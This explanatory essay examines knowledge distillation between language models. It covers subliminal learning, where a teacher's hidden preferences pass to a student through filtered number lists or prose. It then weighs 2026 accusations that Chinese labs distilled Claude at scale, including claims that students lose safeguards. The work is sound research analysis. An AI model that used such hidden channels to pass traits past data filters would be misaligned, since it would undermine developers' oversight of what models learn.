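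The researchers also prove a theorem that helps explain this result. A simplified version uses squared error. Teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change in weights, $\Delta_T$. For any input, let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce that difference, its weights change by

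$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T$$

and the overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input is about. If the teacher's change came from a training step on some task, the student's step will normally improve its performance on that task too. The argument requires $J$ to be the same for both models. If their starting weights differ, the student has a different $J$, the expression is no longer a square, and the student's step could point in any direction. The theorem covers a single small step and does not predict how strong a preference will be after hundreds of steps.

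*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a more specific explanation. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its replies in some direction, such as towards owls. In the study, traits that a steering vector could not induce did not pass to students. The vectors helped to predict number lists mainly when the vector and the lists came from the same model, which fits the weak transfer between models.

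### Is it an artefact of low-rank adapters?

OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service changes a model's weights, so other researchers have turned to open models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 on 10,000 number lists using low-rank adapters (LoRA) of different ranks. Transfer of the animal preference was weak at very low and very high ranks and strongest in between, at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It disappeared with full fine-tuning and did not occur in Llama 3.1. They concluded that the effect comes from LoRA.

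The result also depended on the system message. Qwen models trained at rank 32 under Qwen's default message named the wolf in 50.4% of replies when tested with that message, but in only 12.9% with no system message. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. If refusals behave the same way, a student that declines a request under one system message might comply under another, and a toxicity score from a single prompt format would not reveal the difference.

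In November 2026, Feng, Springer and colleagues replied in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the peak at middle ranks disappeared and transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%.

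Once trained on 500,000 different lists, the fully fine-tuned student acquired the preference strongly, as did students at every rank tested. For high-rank students, repeating the same 10,000 lists for 40 epochs did not make up for the lack of variety. Penalising large changes to the adapter's weights also strengthened transfer. Feng and colleagues suggest that the conditions that strengthen transfer all discourage the student from memorising individual lists and favour a simple change that fits every list, such as a liking for cats.

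This largely settles the dispute. Nief and colleagues were right that full fine-tuning on a small dataset does not pass on the preference, but LoRA is not the cause. However, Feng and colleagues report results for each rank at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so their figures show how large the effect can become, not how large it would be in a typical training run. Their results also mean that developers cannot rely on a low-rank adapter to keep out unwanted traits, just as adapters did not protect old facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

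Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, reached a similar conclusion about LoRA with a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, which acquired a preference under full fine-tuning. They also found exceptions to the rule about shared starting weights. They trained thousands of students on number lists under many different settings and counted how many developed a stronger preference than every control student. It would be rare for more than 5% of the students to do so by chance.

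| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (Pythia 160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

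Transfer between different models therefore occurs, but it is usually small. The strongest cases in Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

The same study shows that part of the signal can come from how often the biased teacher uses each number. The researchers filled new lists with numbers drawn at random at the teacher's rates. Training on these lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia-160M, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In the larger chat models that Cloud and colleagues studied, shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, so the order of the numbers seems to matter more there.

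### A LLaMA student of a GPT teacher

Vicuna, Orca and the students of Gudibande and colleagues all combine a GPT teacher with a LLaMA base model. Different companies pretrained the teacher and the base model separately, and hidden transfer is weakest under those conditions. If ChatGPT had a trait that never showed in its replies, a LLaMA student would probably acquire little of it. The fall in toxicity must have come almost entirely from the readable text, and a developer who deleted the refusals from ShareGPT would probably lose much of the benefit.

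A teacher from the student's own model family does not necessarily pass on its hidden traits. Models of different sizes cannot have the same starting weights, and GPT-4.1 did not reliably pass preferences to its smaller versions. The risk is greatest when a company trains a model on the output of another version built from the same base, or on the model's own output, as in self-distillation.

Cloud and colleagues found that a student could also acquire hidden abilities in small image classifiers when its behaviour matched the teacher's starting point, even though its weights did not. They suggest that training one language model to imitate another might create such a match, but nobody has shown that this happened to Vicuna.

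The other qualification is that ordinary prose has far more room for hints than a list of numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a forum post, reports that normal-looking text passed positive sentiment about Catholicism, New York City and Stalin between model families. Feng and colleagues describe related work in which the teacher answered Alpaca's instructions and a filter removed any answer that seemed to refer to the teacher's preference. The preference still reached students from other families. Later investigation found that people and language models could often identify subtle traces of it in the answers, so this looks like ordinary learning from content the filter missed. A LLaMA student could pick up a GPT model's opinions in the same way, from small choices of emphasis spread over thousands of replies.

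### Whether the teacher's uncertainty passes on

A teacher may give several answers to the same question, and the spread of those answers is one sign of its uncertainty. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, examined whether students inherit this spread. They trained ten copies of DistilGPT2, a very small model, on the slightly larger GPT-2's answers to biomedical questions. Each question had one sampled answer, as in most imitation datasets. The students' answers varied noticeably less than the teacher's.

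A student that sees only one answer per question can still learn the range of answers the teacher gives. If a teacher opens its replies with "Sure" 70% of the time and "Certainly" 30% of the time, both openings will appear at about those rates over thousands of prompts, and a student that learns the general pattern will reproduce them. This matches the earlier result that training on sampled text reduces forward KL on average. A student that memorises the reply to each prompt will instead become nearly certain of one opening for each, which is the outcome the researchers describe, and repeated epochs make it more likely.

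Cui and Pei's own results are mixed. In a second experiment, 20 students with the same starting weights, trained on the same answers, gave slightly more varied answers than the teacher, a difference the researchers consider negligible. Training on five answers per question instead of one brought the students' variation closer to the teacher's and raised the average similarity between the students' answers and the reference answers from 0.319 to 0.353. The researchers also report less hallucination, but this similarity score compares the overall meaning of two texts, so it can stay high when a single name or number is wrong.

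A student that matches the teacher's spread can still be badly calibrated, because it may copy the teacher's confidence without matching its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Suppose a teacher answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 90 right. A student that copies this confidence but answers only half the questions correctly will be 90% confident and right 50 times.

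Cui and Pei come closest to testing whether a student inherits its teacher's confidence, using simple classifiers of handwritten digits. The students' uncertainty closely matched the teacher's, both on digits they classified correctly and on those they got wrong. But these students were about as accurate as their teacher, so the teacher's confidence was appropriate for them too. LLaMA students know much less than ChatGPT, but Gudibande and colleagues found that they write in the same authoritative tone.

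A student can learn to express doubt in the right places if its training replies reflect what it knows, as in Gekhman and colleagues' "I don't know" experiment. But ChatGPT's replies on ShareGPT were not tailored to what LLaMA knew.

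## What laboratories report about imitation at large scale

Gudibande and colleagues thought that broad imitation would need an enormous dataset, far more varied than theirs. In 2026, American AI companies and government agencies said that Chinese companies had collected far more text than that study used from American models and had trained their own models on it. The accusers counted exchanges with the American models but ran no experiments on the models trained on the text, so the evidence is weaker than it may seem from the figures.

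### The accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models. The table gives Anthropic's counts. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, often using other software.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies |
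| Moonshot AI, developer of Kimi | over 3.4 million | agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use |

Most of these targets are skills, which were easier to pass on than facts in earlier experiments. In some exchanges, Claude grades answers for reinforcement learning. The student then trains on its own text and the teacher supplies only a score, so this is not imitation in the sense of the 2023 recipes. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which is closer to Orca's method.

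OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a US House committee that month, according to the online journal Just Security. The three companies Anthropic named had not replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

In September the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models, as Martindale reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

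In the advisory, the agencies say DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on data it drew from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. One of the twelve is GPT-5, which does not fit these dates because OpenAI released it in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may mean later updates of DeepSeek's models, but their list does not establish which American models' outputs were used to train each DeepSeek model.

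### How much text this is

Nathan Lambert, one of the developers of the open Olmo 3 model, responded to Anthropic in his newsletter, Interconnects, with *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He guessed that each exchange held 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would give Moonshot and MiniMax 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. That would be at least a thousand times the 150 million tokens in the largest dataset Gudibande and colleagues used. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set has 20 billion, and Lambert accepts that 150 to 400 billion could meaningfully improve a model.

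He expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have had a negligible effect. That is less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1.

The counts have since grown. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. At Lambert's rate of tokens per exchange, that would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, more than the smallest LLaMA was pretrained on. If Alibaba trained on all of it, the 2023 argument that imitation data is tiny compared with pretraining data would no longer hold.

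Probably no company trained on everything it collected. The agencies say MiniMax also used Claude for its ordinary software development. A coding agent typically resends the earlier part of a task with each new step, so the same text can appear in many exchanges. Developers also usually discard much of what a teacher model writes.

### What the accusers say about the effect

Anthropic writes that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it doesn't measure how much. The closest it comes is reporting that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. MiniMax evidently valued the newer model as a teacher, but the switch doesn't show how much MiniMax's own model improved.

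The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) as a way to transfer capability "with minimal performance loss". This description covers distillation in general, including when a company shrinks its own model and, unlike a rival, can use the full token probabilities. Measured results are more mixed than the phrase implies. Zhan and colleagues found that one student model lost accuracy after training on a stronger teacher's solutions.

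The agencies claim "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower costs, but give no figures in their summary. The claim about costs is plausible. In October 2026 Anthropic charged $20 for a million tokens of output from Claude Opus 5.5, according to the price comparison in Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Even at that price, 400 billion tokens would cost $8 million. But only a better model, not a cheaper way to make the same one, would contradict the 2023 finding.

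Anthropic also says that models built this way are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. This is plausible, because student models learn to refuse from replies that contain refusals, and a collection aimed at coding and tool use would probably contain few. Some safeguards, such as separate programs that screen requests, are outside the model, so training on its replies cannot copy them.

Still, a company can add its own safety training, and Anthropic gives no test results for the accused companies' models. Even a test that measured how often Kimi, for example, complies with dangerous requests could not show whether training on Claude's text had made it more or less compliant.

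### The sceptical view

Lambert doubts that distillation is "a crucial factor" in what the Chinese companies achieve after pretraining. One reason is that a teacher's outputs are hard to use well, and researchers have often found that a particular teacher unexpectedly makes the student worse. Another is that much of a leading model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning, in which the student has to generate the text itself. A teacher's replies cannot replace that text, and generating it takes up most of the computing.

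In a later piece, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that the effect of distillation is shrinking. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for far less of the gain over the base model than it did before developers scaled up reinforcement learning. He adds that the developers of two open recipes, OpenThoughts and Olmo, have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, less obvious model is often a better teacher. If so, losing access to the best American models might set a Chinese company back less than one would expect.

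*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a writer at the AI company Zyphra, similarly argues that the teacher's text serves mostly as a starting point and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The writer suspects that Chinese companies use models rather than human experts because models are far cheaper and give much of the same quality. If so, the companies could have built similar models without Claude, but at greater expense.

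However, a starting point can matter more than its direct effect on scores if the later training works only because of it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is evidence against this for mathematics, since it made large gains through reinforcement learning without first training on example solutions. Long tasks with software tools may be different. Lambert himself expects a teacher model to help most when a company enters a field where it has no training data of its own. His example is a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead.

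The two sides contradict each other most directly over Kimi K3. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced it. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, so somebody did collect such text. Both sides could be partly right if Moonshot gathered the data but used it only in the last stages of training, or gained little from it.

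### The gap between open and closed models

Moonshot and several of the other accused companies release their models' weights, so the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones is a natural place to look for an effect. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures this gap for each open model by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of benchmarks to when the open model's weights became public.

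| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The lag grows by a day for every day without a better open model. By 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is longer.

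Estimates of the lag depend on the measure. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own capabilities index. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. A developer can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, and Lambert thinks that the Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes them look closer than they are. The lag on private questions may be nearer to what a user would notice.

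The gap is much smaller than in 2023 by any of these measures. In *Are open models catching up*, SemiAnalysis averages four benchmarks and sets the best result of the period to 100. On this scale, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Llama 3.1 405B reached 86 in July 2024.

### Why a small gap does not identify its cause

Llama 3.1's lag of 71 days is close to Kimi K3.1 Pro's, and Meta released it before late 2024, the earliest date the agencies give for the Chinese campaigns. By then, a company with enough money for pretraining could evidently come close to the best closed models. That fits the 2023 argument for better base models, though Meta may also have learned from its rivals' outputs.

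Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a laboratory with less computing power to catch up: improve its algorithms and data faster than the leaders do, copy their innovations, or train on their models' outputs. A company can pursue all three at once, but each narrows the gap only if it helps the followers more than the leaders. Leading companies also distil their own models, so they get some of the benefit too.

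According to the forum post, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, well before the largest collections that Anthropic reports. This timing also does not settle whether imitation at scale has achieved much, because the gap might have widened further without it. Raschka's index puts Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro closer to the leaders than R1 was.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is the closest thing to a comparison case. *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (Stan, 2026) cites a report that the company's founder forbade researchers to train on competitors' outputs and accepted slower progress as a result. Several smaller companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation have since overtaken it. This would be expected if imitation helps a great deal, but the companies also differ in staff, computing power and priorities, and the ban is known only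 from press reports. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from the newsletter Interconnected, predicts that losing access to competitors' models would be only "a temporary setback", worst for the independent laboratories. Nobody has yet been able to check that prediction.

Nearly everyone who has published an estimate has a stake in the answer. Anthropic sells access to the models in question and argues in the same statement that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China. The agencies rely at least partly on evidence that outsiders cannot see. On the other side, Lambert and the writer at Zyphra work on models trained partly on other models' outputs, and restrictions on the practice could affect them. Their claims may still be true, but these are reasons to prefer measurements, although hardly any exist.

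The accused companies do not publish their training data. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms of use give them another reason not to, because they forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. A company that named Claude as a teacher model would be admitting a breach. The Vicuna Team, by contrast, could say openly where its conversations came from.

Outsiders have to infer imitation from the models' behaviour. Some Chinese models have generated responses identifying themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to Claude's text in their fine-tuning data. A name that recurs throughout the data is among the easiest things for a student model to copy, so we can't infer much from it about whether the model also learned to write better code.

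A proper test would train two copies of one base model, one on a rival's outputs and the other on the same amount of text from human experts or the company's own models. Both would then go through the same reinforcement learning. The accused companies are best placed to run this experiment, but publishing it would confirm the accusation.
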